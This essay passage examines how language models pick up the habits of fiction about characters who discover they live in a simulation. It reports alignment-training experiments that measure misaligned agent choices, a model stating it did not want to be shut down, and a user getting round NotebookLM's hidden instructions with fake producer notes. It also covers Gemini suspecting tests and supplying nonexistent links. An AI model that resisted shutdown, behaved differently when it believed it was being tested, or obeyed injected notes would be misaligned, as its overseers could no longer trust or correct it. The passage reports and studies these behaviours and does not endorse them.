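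It is unclear why fiction worked for Anthropic and hardly at all for Tice and colleagues. Anthropic's models were more capable, and its stories explained the AI's choices. But the two groups also used different tests, one with multiple-choice questions and the other with an agent that could send emails.

By December 2026 Anthropic was more cautious about alignment training in general. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that such training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. *Teaching Claude Why* had given an earlier example. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted temptations very similar to those in the tests reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to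 about 3 percent. A story may similarly teach a behaviour that appears only in scenes much like the original, and it is hard to predict which stories will have a wider effect.

### Whether later training erases the stories

Rigby, Saremi and colleagues (2026), in *The Storyteller in the Model*, review the literature and argue that chatbots inherit storytelling habits from their training text. They also state a serious objection to their own thesis. After pretraining, developers retrain a model on human judgements of its answers, sometimes with fresh judgements every week, so the chatbot people use is no longer the model that learned from novels. If it behaves like a character in a thriller, the cause could be the thrillers it was trained on or the judgements of its answers. They also point out that storytelling conventions do not explain how language models write code and solve new mathematical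 problems. However, a model with these abilities may still have learned the conventions of thrillers.

Experiments can avoid the main difficulty by changing only the earlier text and keeping the later training the same. Tice and colleagues gave all four of their models identical post-training. When the models were then instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the one that had seen extra documents about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the unfiltered model. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different documents about how an AI should behave, then gave them identical fine-tuning, and found that the models could still end up with different values. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their constitution documents also persisted through reinforcement learning, in which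 a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score.

Early text can therefore have effects that later training does not remove. But Tice and colleagues used much lighter post-training than a commercial chatbot receives, and no reinforcement learning. After post-training, their model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AIs made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on unfiltered data, possibly because early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier to train away. So a large amount of dark science fiction in the training data does not necessarily make a chatbot behave worse.

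These comparisons also cannot show where a particular sentence came from. For a commercial chatbot, that would require training a second version without the suspected stories, which nobody outside the company could do. Researchers can instead estimate which training documents most affected a given output. *Story Imprinting* describes a 2023 study of this kind by Roger Grosse and colleagues, who examined an assistant's statement that it did not want to be shut down. One of the most influential documents was about a person struggling to survive in a desert. When a model writes a character who begs its makers for mercy, stories about hostages may likewise have influenced the output more than *Simulacron-3* did.

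### Stories about discovering a simulation

None of these studies trained a model on stories in which someone discovers a simulation, or removed such stories from the training data to see what changed. The filter in *Alignment Pretraining* may have removed some, since many involve sinister computers. But it also removed a lot of other text, and the test questions were about how AIs behave.

The experiments show that a model can learn from fiction how a certain kind of person responds to a certain kind of event, and can apply this to situations the fiction did not contain. A plot move in which someone notices that the baker repeats himself, and then tests him, is also a response of this kind. So when a generated character tests its world, it is reasonable to suspect that the model is reproducing a plot move it learned from stories.

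It is unclear how strongly ordinary novels teach this. *Story Imprinting* used thousands of short stories with nearly identical structures. When the researchers mixed such stories with text more like normal pretraining data, the rival characters' habits transferred to a base model much more weakly. Real discovery stories are also far more varied than tales of insulted helpers. And a character may test the world because that is the sensible thing to do, just as someone who had never heard of *The Matrix* might ask the baker an odd question.

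Researchers could use the same method to test the script directly. They could write several thousand stories in which a character notices something repeating and sets up a test, and a matching set in which the character blames lack of sleep and goes home. They could fine-tune one copy of a model on each set, then have both copies write about someone who notices a different oddity, such as a shadow pointing toward the sun, and count how often that person runs a test. A clear difference would show that models can learn this move from stories. To find out whether models have already learned it from existing novels, researchers would have to pretrain a model twice, with and without those novels, which would take another 20,000 hours or so on H100 chips for each small model.

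## Being told by someone who knows

In the best-known recordings of generated characters learning that they are artificial, a person told them, and they worked nothing out for themselves. Stories use the same shortcut, as when the contact unit in *Simulacron-3* tells Douglas Hall that Hall's own world is a simulation too.

Being told that the world is fake is weak evidence by itself, since nearly everyone who says this to a stranger is joking, ill or promoting something. A writer who wants the hero to believe the messenger therefore has to provide some proof or give the hero doubts beforehand. *The Matrix* (1999), written and directed by Lana and Lilly Wachowski, does both.

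### Neo and the two pills

Neo works as a programmer and spends his nights hacking. One night, an unknown sender writes on his computer screen that the Matrix has him and that he should follow the white rabbit. The message ends with "Knock, knock", and a moment later somebody knocks. One of the visitors has a white rabbit tattoo. The sender knew what was about to happen at Neo's door, which gives Neo some reason to take the sender seriously.

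In *The Matrix*, Neo keeps his illegal software in a hollowed-out copy of *Simulacra and Simulation*, by the French theorist Jean Baudrillard. The filmmakers named Baudrillard as an inspiration, but he disowned the film (Laist, 2011, *Bullet-Time in Simulation City*).

Morpheus, who leads a group of people living outside the Matrix, tells Neo that nobody can explain what the Matrix is, and offers him two pills instead. The blue one will let Neo wake up in bed and believe whatever he wants, and the red one will let him find out the truth. Neo takes the red pill without knowing what he is agreeing to, and it turns out to be part of a program for locating his body. Cypher, a member of the group who agreed in the same way, has never forgiven Morpheus. He complains that Morpheus tricked them all, and that they would have refused the pill if he had told them what it led to.

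*Total Recall* (1990) had already featured a messenger with a red pill. A doctor visits the hero, Quaid, in a hotel room on Mars, tells him that he is dreaming in a chair on Earth, and asks him to swallow the pill as a sign that he wants to come back. Quaid has it in his mouth when he sees a drop of sweat on the doctor's face. He concludes that the doctor is afraid of his gun, which a figure in a dream would have no reason to be, and shoots him. The film never settles whether he was right.

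Neo gets much better proof. He wakes in a pod full of fluid, with cables plugged into his body, and sees countless other people in pods around him. His eyes hurt because he has never used them. Morpheus later explains that machines keep human beings like this for the energy their bodies produce. Neo breaks down only after he hears this, though he has already seen the evidence. He says he doesn't believe it, shouts that he wants out, and vomits. Morpheus apologises because the group has a rule against freeing people above a certain age, who find it hard to let go of the world they knew.

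Cypher believes it all and wishes he didn't. Over a steak he knows is unreal, he offers to betray Morpheus to Agent Smith, one of the programs that police the Matrix, if Smith will put him back in the simulation. He wants to be rich and important, and to remember nothing.

Both Neo's proof and Cypher's plan depend on their having bodies outside the Matrix. A messenger could tell a simulated being the truth, and could perhaps change its world in a way that nobody inside could, but could not wake it up outside the simulation, because it has no body there.

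In a chat, a user can make such a change just by typing it. If the user writes that the moon has just gone out, the model will usually continue with a moonless sky. But then the proof comes from the same person as the claim, and the character has no independent way to check it.

### A game demo set in the Matrix

In May 2023 Replica Studios (2023), a company that made artificial voices, announced software that let players talk with non-player characters, the video game characters that no player controls. It released a demo set in the city of *The Matrix Awakens*, a sample project for the game engine Unreal. Players walked up to characters in the street and spoke to them through a microphone. A language model from OpenAI wrote the replies, and Replica's software voiced them and moved the characters' lips to match.

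Developers can steer characters like these with prompts about the game world, as The Decoder explained at the time. They can also write a backstory for each character, but The FPS Review's *New Matrix Awakens Unreal Engine Demo Lets Players Talk to NPCs* lists this feature as unavailable in the demo. So if a character mentioned its past, the player had not typed it in beforehand.

Two years later, Zachary Small described a player's video of the demo in "The Unnerving Future of A.I.-Fueled Video Games" (The New York Times, 28 July 2025). The player told the characters that everything was fake and they were only lines of code, according to the passage quoted in PC Gamer's *The New York Times thinks generative AI is like Pac-Man ghosts*. A woman in a gray sweater replied, "Am I real or not?" Tangermann's *In Disturbing Demo, AI-Powered Video Game Characters Panic* quotes another reply from the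 article, by a man who says he needs to "find my way out of this simulation and back to my wife" and adds, "Can't you see I'm in distress?"

The player told the man he was code. The wife and the wish to leave came from the model, unless Replica had written them into his instructions. They don't fit what the player told him, because a line of code has no home outside the simulation to go back to, and any wife he had would be in the city with him. His reply would suit someone like Neo, who has a body and a life outside the simulation.

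PC Gamer attributed the replies to training data: people have written about machines becoming self-aware, so a model trained on their writing produces similar lines when a player tells it that it is a machine. This is probably right in outline, but self-aware machines in fiction don't usually search for their wives. The replies seem to draw on a related kind of story, in which a human being is trapped in a false world.

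The setting may have encouraged it. When a reporter for Freethink asked a character called Chelsie whether she knew she was in a computer game, she answered, "I don't know what I am or where I am." The reporter had not told her that she was in one, but the question was enough of a hint. A few other characters seemed not to know the *Matrix* films, but when the reporter asked one of them to name a science fiction film from 1999, she named *The Matrix* and called it one of her favourites.

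*Linguistic Simulacra* (You, 2024), a master's thesis at Utrecht University, studies the linguistic techniques the demo's characters use to convey the franchise's ideas about virtual and actual worlds. It treats the dialogue as part of the franchise, which is reasonable for a demo set in the franchise's city. Talk of simulations is unsurprising in that setting, but it would be harder to explain if a character in a farming game asked for the way out.

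The characters knew very little about the world they were doubting. Freethink's reporter asked a man in a grey suit what he was wearing, and he said a rainbow shirt. When the reporter corrected him, he said he must have been daydreaming. The game displayed the suit, but the language model evidently had no information about it. In one clip described in Looper's *A Real-Life Matrix*, a player asks a character for his email address, and the character asks what "a dress" has to do with anything. The model was working from a transcript of the player's speech, which could be wrong.

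The replies that became famous sounded like lines from a film, but not everyone in the city panicked. Coconote's *Unreal Engine 5* (2024) is a set of machine-made notes on a video in which a player tries to convince the characters that they live in a simulation. It lists some who took offence and others who were confused, indifferent or accepting. One woman lost interest and walked away. People in a real street might respond in roughly the same way.

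The woman in the gray sweater is more credulous than Neo, since she begins to doubt her own existence when a passer-by tells her to. In stories, the passer-by is nearly always right, because a writer rarely needs a stranger who is just mistaken. A model that has learned from stories may therefore treat such a message as far more reliable than it would be in life. Chat models also tend to go along with what users tell them, which would produce the same reply even if the model had learned nothing from fiction.

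### The podcast hosts and their producers

NotebookLM is a Google research tool that can turn a user's documents into a podcast called the Deep Dive, in which two artificial hosts discuss the material. *NotebookLM's automatically generated podcasts are surprisingly effective* (Willison, 2024) quotes an interview in which Steven Johnson of Google described the procedure. The software generates an outline and then a detailed script, which it revises after a round of criticism. It then adds "disfluencies", the pauses and false starts of ordinary speech. Latent Space's *How NotebookLM Was Made* attributes these to the audio model instead of the script. On either account, the hosts would stammer whether they were discussing terrible news or a physics paper.

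In late September 2024, a recording spread in which the hosts announce that they have learned they are AI. The investor Olivia Moore posted it on X, and both Neowin and radioinfo's *AI Podcasters confronted with an existential crisis* credit her with making it. Willison instead credits the Reddit user Lawncareguy85, who explained how it was done, and IBTimes UK's *Fake Or Real?* also traces it to Reddit.

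After other attempts to get the hosts to say they were AI had failed, the Reddit user concluded that Google's hidden instructions required them to act as human podcasters under all circumstances. The user got around this with a page of "production notes" addressed to the Deep Dive as if from its producers. According to the notes, the year was 2034, this was the final episode after ten years, the hosts had been AI the entire time, and the producers were about to deactivate them.

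In the recording, the hosts tell listeners that their own memories and families are fabricated. One says he tried to call his wife because he needed to hear her voice to know she was real, but the number did not exist, and it was as if she had never existed. The hosts apologise to the audience and wonder about their own fate. *When you discover you're not real* (2024), a post on the discussion site MetaFilter, quotes some of their later lines, including "Is it like going to sleep?" and "I'm scared".

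The producers, the last episode and the deactivation came from the notes. Their author doesn't mention a wife or a phone call when describing them, so the model probably added both. The call is a small test of whether the world is real, but the model generated the result too. NotebookLM had no telephone or record of a number, so the dead line is no better evidence than any other detail in a story.

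The hosts reacted this way only once. In all the author's other attempts, they discussed the notes as if they were about another podcast and called them a "fictional scenario". Willison got a similar result when he gave NotebookLM his own article about the recording. The hosts found the story of the AI hosts and the missing wife hilarious, if a little sad, and then remarked that NotebookLM makes podcasts much as they do on the Deep Dive. They had all the facts they needed to recognize themselves, but the model never had them do so.

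Hosts can also talk about themselves as a product without panicking. Latent Space's interview with two of NotebookLM's developers opens with a generated introduction in which the hosts cheerfully mention the audio overviews they have made since launch and promise to keep getting better. That script cast them as guests on a friendly show, whereas the earlier production notes had asked for a farewell episode, which is a sad kind of episode.

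Listeners who have only the recording can easily give the model too much credit. Scientific American's *Will AI Audio Replace Podcasts?* includes a clip in which a host wonders whether their memories are made up. The hosts are discussing a message that calls them AI and, by their account, suggests checking by trying to remember their mothers' names. The person who wrote the message had already raised the subject of false memories, although it sounds like the host's own idea.

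### Who wrote the lines in "Prompt Theory"

On 22 May 2025 the filmmaker Hashem Al-Ghaili released "Prompt Theory", a video about what would happen if AI-generated characters refused to accept that they were artificial, according to Blockchain News' *AI Prompt Theory Video Goes Viral*. He made it with Veo 3, a Google model that generates video with matching speech from a written description, or prompt. The clips include stand-up comedians, street interviews and angry protesters, according to Chortle's *Can you believe what these stand-ups are saying about AI?* (2025), and they mock the belief that people are made of prompts.

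Other characters in the series accept the theory and resent it. *The Prompt Theory Phenomenon* quotes an elderly woman in a hospital bed, who tells her unseen author that he could have written a prompt that made her happy. A man on a porch complains that the author could have had him live in any year and chose 2020.

Al-Ghaili almost certainly wrote these lines himself, or approved them after a chatbot had drafted them. Veo 3 generated each clip of about eight seconds from a separate prompt, so somebody had to put the joke about prompt theory into both the comedian's prompt and the protesters' prompt. Khalil, who made a similar series called "I'm Just a Prompt", has published his method. He typed a short description of a scene, including a woman's line about a man who "told me I was just a prompt". ChatGPT expanded this into directions for the camera, the lighting and the delivery of the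 dialogue, and Veo 3 generated the clip.

If Al-Ghaili worked in a similar way, the models generated the faces, voices and performances, and perhaps some of the wording. His comedians are then much closer to Neo than to the podcast hosts, because they are new characters in the old story, with a human author. We can learn little from them about what a language model does when somebody tells a character that it is artificial. Each comedian is doing what a prompt specified, although *The Prompt Theory Phenomenon* describes them as rebelling against their prompts.

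The videos could still affect later models. The same essay suggests that people who make them are teaching AI systems how to express distress about being artificial. Similarly, one MetaFilter commenter joked that the podcast hosts were on Reddit and so would soon be "recycled back into AI". Such an effect is plausible because models can pick up habits from stories about other people, but nobody has measured the effect of these clips.

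### How characters take the news

In these stories, characters who are told what they are usually deny it at first, and their denial proves very little. In Philip K. Dick's "Impostor" (1953), security officers tell Spence Olham that he is a robot built to replace the real Olham, with a bomb inside him. He is sure they are wrong because he remembers his whole life. But the robot would have the same memories and be just as sure, and he eventually finds the real Olham's body. Liam, a character in the Replica demo, has the same problem when he insists, in Coconote's notes, that the world feels real. He would say this whether or not the world was real.

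The missing wife also has precedents in earlier films. In *Total Recall*, Quaid's wife tells him that their marriage is only an implanted memory. The closest match for the podcast host's phone call is a scene in the animated film *Ghost in the Shell* (1995), in which investigators tell a garbage collector that he has no wife or daughter and that somebody hacked his memory. He has been showing a workmate a photograph that he believes is of his daughter, but there is no girl in it.

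An OpenAI model and a Google model each wrote a male character who was told he was not real, and each gave him a wife. Two cases do not establish a pattern, but a wife is an easy detail for a hurried writer to invent. The character can say "my wife" without introducing her, and she is the last person whose existence he would expect to doubt.

The fear of being switched off recalls HAL 9000, who tells the astronaut disconnecting him in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that he is afraid, and then sings "Daisy Bell" as his mind fails. In the sequel *2010* (1984), he asks his designer, Dr. Chandra, whether he will dream. MetaFilter users noticed the resemblance and answered the podcast hosts with a line of the song and the question to Chandra. But the production notes had announced a deactivation, and almost any character would react to that. In the Replica demo, the player said only that everything was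 fake, and none of the characters quoted asks about being switched off.

Other reactions also closely follow what the character is told. Looper reports that when a player told one of Replica's characters that he had recorded their last conversation for YouTube and that people had enjoyed it, the character seemed scared and asked why he would do that. Truman might have asked his producer the same question. Laughing Squid's *A Dystopian ‘Documentary’ About the Incomplete Repetitive Lives of AI Actors* quotes a later mock documentary by Al-Ghaili, in which AI actors say they spend the time between scenes in "a white void", like the one where Morpheus explains the Matrix to Neo.

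Bargaining is common in the stories but almost absent from these recordings. HAL promises to do better if the astronaut will stop, and Cypher trades his friends for a new life. The man in the Replica demo asks for sympathy but offers nothing for it, and the podcast hosts never ask the producers to reconsider. A closer case is an anecdote from a reader of *The Prompt Theory Phenomenon* about a character in a story written with ChatGPT, who quit and refused to continue. A character can only bargain with somebody who can grant what it asks. Replica's characters were talking to a stranger with a microphone, and the hosts were talking to listeners who could do nothing for them.

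## Noticing that something in the world is wrong

A character may begin to doubt the world without being told anything, because of a detail that doesn't fit, like the cat that walks past Neo twice or the colleague whom only Douglas Hall remembers. Similar things happen to real people. Philip K. Dick once reached in the dark for the cord of a bathroom light and found a switch on the wall instead, and he could not remember ever having had a bathroom with a cord. He told Charles Platt, in an interview reprinted on a fan site, that this led him to write *Time Out of Joint* (1959), a novel about a man who lives in a fake town.

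### How much a glitch proves

Dick's bathroom was presumably in the ordinary world, where people misremember things all the time. A glitch is evidence of an artificial world only so far as it is likelier to happen there than in an ordinary one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, expresses this in terms of odds:

odds after the glitch = odds before the glitch × P(glitch | artificial world) ÷ P(glitch | ordinary world)

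Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone starts with odds of 1 to 10,000 that the world is artificial. Suppose also that in an ordinary world 50 people in 100 reach at some time for a light cord that was never there, and that in an artificial world the makers' mistakes raise the number to 60. Reaching for a missing cord then multiplies the odds by 60/50, or 1.2, so they become 1.2 to 10,000.

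Now suppose the same person finds sheet copper under the cement of the cellar floor. If one ordinary cellar in a million has such a floor, and one artificial cellar in a hundred, the discovery multiplies the odds that the world is artificial by 10,000, which makes an artificial world about as likely as an ordinary one.

The probability of seeing a glitch in an artificial world is hard to estimate because it depends on the makers. Careful makers would leave no visible flaws, so someone who has never seen a glitch has learned very little from that. Several glitches may also be no stronger evidence than one, because they can share a cause. A man with a fever can see ten impossible things in an afternoon, all because of the fever, and it would be a mistake to multiply the odds ten times. A second witness would help him more than seeing another glitch himself.

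### Copper under the cellar floor

Guy Burckhardt, the hero of Pohl's *The Tunnel Under the World* (1955), finds copper under his cellar floor. He wakes screaming on June 15 from a dream of an explosion and notices small oddities all day: a stranger is working at the cigar stand, the elevator plays advertisements for brands he doesn't know, and his boss, who always comes in, has stayed at home. Each has an innocent explanation, but Burckhardt reflects that "the wrong things were wrong," since a place is familiar because of its usual faults, such as a latch that sticks or a light switch that needs an extra push.

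The switch at the head of Burckhardt's stairs has a weak spring. One night it breaks and blows a fuse, and when he goes down to the cellar to replace the fuse, he moves a trunk and sees metal under it. He takes a hammer to the floor and finds more metal everywhere. The boat he once built down there looks right from above, but inside it is a tangle of rough braces. Whoever copied the house reproduced even the worn-out switch, and its failure led Burckhardt to the parts they had copied less carefully.

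Burckhardt wonders whether he has gone mad. He crawls under the boat, hoping he imagined it, and falls asleep there. When he wakes up, the newspaper and the telephone weather service both give the date as June 15 again. His wife says the switch never stuck, and when he takes her to see it, he finds it back in the wall and working, so a doctor would have good reason to think he is mad.

At the office he finds the morning's mail on his desk, still sealed. He remembers that one envelope contains an order for twenty thousand feet of acoustic tile and another contains a complaint. He opens them and is right about both. If he had only dreamed the previous day, he would be unlikely to know what was in his unopened mail, so this is much stronger evidence than his memory of a broken switch. He doesn't tell anyone. He had been about to say something to the receptionist when he saw her tearing June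 14 off her calendar.

His second witness is Swanson, a nervous acquaintance who has lived through the same date for weeks by hiding in a darkroom at midnight. Swanson blames Martians, or possibly Russians. Burckhardt finds some papers in an office and works out that advertising men are responsible, but he guesses that they are using hypnosis. In fact, everyone in town died in the explosion. An advertising man named Dorchin copied their minds into tiny robots and put them in a tabletop model of the town, where he tests a different campaign on them each time June 15 repeats. Because the town is a physical object, Burckhardt is not quite a simulated being, though his situation is very similar. The glitches showed the two men that something was wrong with their town, but did little to help them find out what.

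Pohl also explains why the glitches exist. One of Dorchin's robots says that Dorchin didn't need to get every detail right, because maintenance crews erase the day from everyone's memory at midnight, before a discovery can spread. Glitches may therefore be common in such a world even though almost nobody remembers one. Burckhardt remembered his only because the crew missed him under the boat. They have evidently caught up with him by the last scene, when he wakes on June 15 and remembers only a bad dream.

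### The soft-drink stand

Ragle Gumm, in Dick's novel, lives in a quiet American town in 1959 and supports himself by winning the same newspaper contest over and over. One day he tries to buy a beer at a soft-drink stand in the park. The stand dissolves in front of him, along with the man behind the counter, and leaves a slip of paper with the words "SOFT-DRINK STAND" on it. Ragle thinks that he may be dying, and then that it is happening to him again. The scene is probably the most famous that Dick ever wrote, according to Clark, in *The Secret of the Soft-Drink Stand Explained at Last!*

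Ragle has a collection of these slips, but they are weak evidence, since he could have printed them himself. His nephew Sammy has found some too, though. Then his brother-in-law, Vic, reaches for a light cord that isn't there, as Dick had done. According to TV Tropes, Vic's experience makes Ragle wonder whether the fault lies in the world instead of in his own head. A missing cord is almost no evidence by itself, but this happened to someone else, so Ragle's illness could not have caused it.

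Vic also checks privately. In a passage quoted on the fan site's *Time Out of Joint* page, he goes through all the lights he can think of, at home, at the store and in friends' houses, and finds that every one has a wall switch. So he did not pick up the habit in any room he remembers. Either his hand made a mistake, or he once lived somewhere he has forgotten. In the novel he has forgotten a great deal. The year is really about 1998, and Earth is at war with colonists on the Moon. Ragle can predict where their missiles will land, and unknowingly does so by entering the contest. The authorities built the town to keep him calm, and altered the memories of most of Ragle's neighbours to match.

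None of this explains the soft-drink stand. As Clark points out, the town is real and has 1,600 people, any of whom could have run a real stand. One reader has suggested that the slips prompt people to imagine objects that the builders left out. Clark objects that Ragle saw the stand from too far away to read a slip of paper. Other slips say "DOOR" and "BOWL OF FLOWERS", and the builders could easily have supplied a door.

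So the strangest glitch in the book is poor evidence for the truth about the town. A town of wood and plaster is no more likely than any other to contain a stand that turns into its own name. The glitch would fit much better in a computer simulation, where an object might fail to load and leave its label behind, or in a piece of writing, where the stand was only ever words. Ragle comes close to the second idea when he speculates that "we live in words."

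### A mobile phone in a Victorian story

*Janus' GPT Wrangling*, a 2022 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reported that the language model GPT-3, with the right prompts, could produce stories in which the characters gradually realized that some kind of fiction engine was writing them. The post relied on the account of janus, the writer who had proposed calling language models simulators. Janus said that this happened most often when GPT-3 made a mistake, such as having a character in a Victorian story take out her cell phone.

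Because the program draws each token by chance, an unlikely word will sometimes get in, and an old model like GPT-3 could also lose track of the story's period. Plain generation can't go back and remove the phone, so the model has to continue a document that contains both gaslight and a mobile phone. Few historical novels contain both, because an editor would have caught the mistake. The combination is more common in stories about time travel, dreams and simulations, so the model is likely to continue in one of those genres and have a character remark on the phone. Like Ines's test of the baker, the remark then makes further suspicion more likely.

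Glitches, like strangers with news about the world, are far more reliable evidence in fiction than in life, and a model that has learned from novels is likely to give them the weight they have in fiction. When Dick gave Vic his own experience of a missing light cord in the bathroom, he turned a meaningless moment into evidence that the town was a fake.

The Victorian woman with the phone is right, in a sense, to suspect that something is producing her world, since the phone is there because GPT-3 made a mistake. But if janus had typed the phone into the story as a joke, GPT-3 would probably have continued in much the same way, so her suspicions are no sign that the model had detected its own error. It is also unclear how often this happened, as the post doesn't report how many stories contained a mistake or in how many of those the characters noticed. Many characters may have treated the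 mistakes as normal.

### Harry Potter and the choice of branches

The longest example in the post is an imitation chapter of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a popular fan novel. Professor Quirrell teaches Harry about magical books that contain many possible stories at once. He says Tom Riddle has created spirits who are "self-aware solely on the book's pages", where they argue and compete. A slide in his presentation starts to type itself. Harry suggests that while he is reading the paper, "it's creating a universe", and Quirrell seems pleased.

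This is a fair description of what a language model does with characters, and the blogger had seen no GPT-3 character come closer to working out where it was. But Quirrell explains nearly everything, and Harry mostly repeats it in his own words. Harry sees something odd when the slide types itself, but he takes it as a demonstration of how the magic works. He never concludes that he is a spirit on a page too.

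Human selection also shaped the passage heavily. Janus had built a tool called Loom, which turns a story into a branching tree and lets the writer choose among several continuations at any point. After using it for a long time, janus picked a favourite result, and the blogger quoted the best parts. The post calls this a "rigged demo".

Someone making choices like these, picking one of four continuations at each of ten points, reads only 40 passages but selects one of 4¹⁰ (more than a million) possible routes through the story. If they always pick the most self-aware continuation, the finished story will be much more self-aware than what the model usually writes. Janus also had hundreds of hours of practice with GPT-3, according to the LessWrong post *preface to simulacra and simulation selections from the work*. The finished chapter is therefore good evidence that GPT-3 could write such sentences,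 but poor evidence of how often it would write them without such selection.

### An email from two hours ahead

Newer models often write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and developers sometimes publish extracts. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) includes several in which the model comments on something odd in its surroundings. In one test, the model had to achieve a devious objective without raising suspicion. In its reasoning, the model gave the current time as 06:00, but the email it had just written was timestamped 08:00. It wrote that this "might be a simulation artifact", or it might have misread the current time. It then assumed this was the right email and carried on.

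Under his boat, Burckhardt considers the same two possibilities, that the fault is in the world or in himself. Gemini mentioned both in one sentence and didn't need to choose between them. It left out the more ordinary possibility that a time-zone setting caused the difference of exactly two hours. Still, it had good reason to be suspicious, because the mailbox was part of a test.

The model's word "simulation" probably referred to a test environment. That claim is much smaller than Hall's or Neo's, and much more likely from the start. Developers routinely train and test models in artificial environments, so a model that finds a slightly faulty mailbox should start from odds far better than 1 to 10,000 that it is in one.

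The model may also have learned from its training how such environments tend to behave. In another test, a calculator gave wrong answers, and the model considered whether to correct them. It reasoned that "usually in these environments" it is best to stick with a strange tool, because a later check may depend on the tool's results. A student who has taken many badly written exams might reason the same way, and a model could learn to do so without ever having seen a story about a false world.

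Another line Google published, "My trust in reality is fading", sounds much more like fiction. It comes from a training run in which the model's reasoning also included an emoticon of someone flipping a table. According to Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro expressed frustration in "overly emotional ways" when a situation seemed contradictory or impossible, sometimes along with the thought that its environment might be unrealistic.

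The line is hard to interpret because Google doesn't say what the task was. A tired programmer might say the same thing about a stubborn bug without thinking of a simulation. Google's researchers were also searching large amounts of training output for anything unusual, partly with automated tools, so they would have found the most dramatic lines first. They call this early work and give no figure for how often such outbursts occurred.

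Despite this kind of suspicion, Gemini 3 Pro solved only three of eleven challenges that test whether a model can work out the relevant details of its situation and use them. Google's researchers also looked for cases in which the model did badly on purpose because it knew it was being tested, and found none. Models are getting better at telling when they are being evaluated, as Drew reports in *AI Evaluators Struggle with Models That Know When They’re Being Tested*, so passages about odd timestamps may become more common.

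### Real news that looked fake

Gemini has also claimed that something was wrong when nothing was. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) reports that Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025 and that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried it a day early. When he told it the year, the model "refused to believe me that it is 2025", he wrote in a post quoted in The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*. Its pretraining data ended in 2024, and it had no internet connection at first. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model accused Karpathy of tricking it, then expressed astonishment and apologised once it could look things up.

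Users had already described the same problem with Gemini 2.5. In March 2025, according to the forum post *Time craziness from the past*, a user sent the model a screenshot of a phone showing the day's date, and the model called it "hypothetical". *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* describes another case, in which the model attributed dates in 2025 to a wrong clock on the user's computer. That explanation was also mistaken, but it was an ordinary one that didn't involve trickery or an imaginary future.

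By February 2026 Gemini 3 Pro could search the web, but it still treated some search results from 2026 as fake. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, Kaufman (2026) asked it who leads the Department of War. It answered correctly, but wrote in its reasoning that the news reports suggested "alternate reality or satire" because they came from 2026. When Kaufman asked about a television show, it concluded that its search results were "almost certainly simulated" and that someone was testing how it handled information about the future. When he asked about the most surprising events of 2026, it considered that the system clock might be wrong, that he might be asking for predictions, or that the setting might be fictional.

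In terms of the formula, Gemini's reasoning gave too low a probability to seeing a date well after the end of its training data in an ordinary world. Companies take months to release a model, and people then use it for months or years more, so almost every conversation in ordinary use takes place after the model's training data ends. A report from 2026 is therefore unsurprising in an ordinary world.

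Ragle Gumm has a similar experience when he digs up a magazine about Marilyn Monroe, whom he has never heard of because she is missing from his town's version of 1959. The magazine is genuine, and it looks wrong to him only because everything he knows comes from a fake town. He eventually concludes that his own picture of the world is false, whereas in Kaufman's examples Gemini kept relying on outdated information and treated genuine evidence as suspect.

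A web search convinced Karpathy's Gemini, but Kaufman's treated the search results as part of the pretence. Once a model assumes that somebody is faking its evidence, another search can hardly change its conclusion, because a faker could have produced any result. Kaufman found that Gemini still nearly always reached a reasonable answer, because it would answer as if the supposedly hypothetical world were real. *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future* reports a worse outcome, in which a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity accepted Gemini's offer to add references to a website and found that the links it supplied did not exist. Gemini then explained why it had thought that 2026 was still to come.

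## Testing the world from inside

A character who runs a test decides beforehand what to look for. Burckhardt found the copper in his cellar by accident, but Hall, in Rusnak's film, drove to a place where Fuller expected the landscape to stop. Any such prediction depends on a guess about how the makers work. Most of the tests in stories and in the physics literature fall into four kinds.

| Test | Result that would count | What it assumes about the makers |
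|---|---|---|
| Go to the edge | Scenery that stops or does not respond | They left out places where they expected nobody to go |
| Overload the computation | Missing detail, or makers who step in | Their computer has limits, and they cannot just let the world run slowly |
| Look for a grid or rounding errors | Measurements that vary with direction or share the same tiny error | They calculate everything by one crude method |
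| Create a paradox | A world that halts or contradicts itself | Their program has to settle whether the inhabitants' statements are true |

An overload is hard to notice from inside. If the computer falls behind, it calculates the characters' thoughts late along with everything else, so a clock and the person watching it slow down together. The makers might also intervene. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, suggests that they could stop a simulated civilisation from using too much computing power, or end it soon after it started doing so.

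The paradox test recalls stories in which a contradiction disables a machine. In the 1967 *Star Trek* episode "I, Mudd", an android shuts down when a man tells it that he is lying. A simulated world need not have this weakness. When an inhabitant says "this sentence is false", the program has to calculate how the tongue and the air move, which does not depend on whether the sentence is true.

### A Copy in the shower

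In Greg Egan's *Permutation City* (1994), Paul Durham tries several tests in one morning. He is a Copy, a computer model of a living man's body and brain, and he wakes in June 2045 in a simulated flat in Sydney. He briefly hopes he is still the original and has forgotten coming home from the clinic that scanned him. Then he speaks a password, and a window full of icons appears in the air. Bostrom gives almost the same example of conclusive evidence, a window that pops up in front of you with the message that you are living in a computer simulation.

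All four earlier Copies shut themselves down within fifteen minutes of waking, by their own clocks. Paul tries to do the same, but the emergency lever comes away in his hand. The original Durham has disabled it and left him an explanatory note.

In the shower, Paul examines the drops of water on his skin. The computer models his body in far more detail than the rest of the flat, so any flaw should show where the water touches him, but he can't see one. The simulation's limits are easier to see outside the flat. He kicks a neighbour's door as hard as he can, but the paint isn't marked. There is nothing behind the door, and the view from his window is mostly a recording that he could never walk into.

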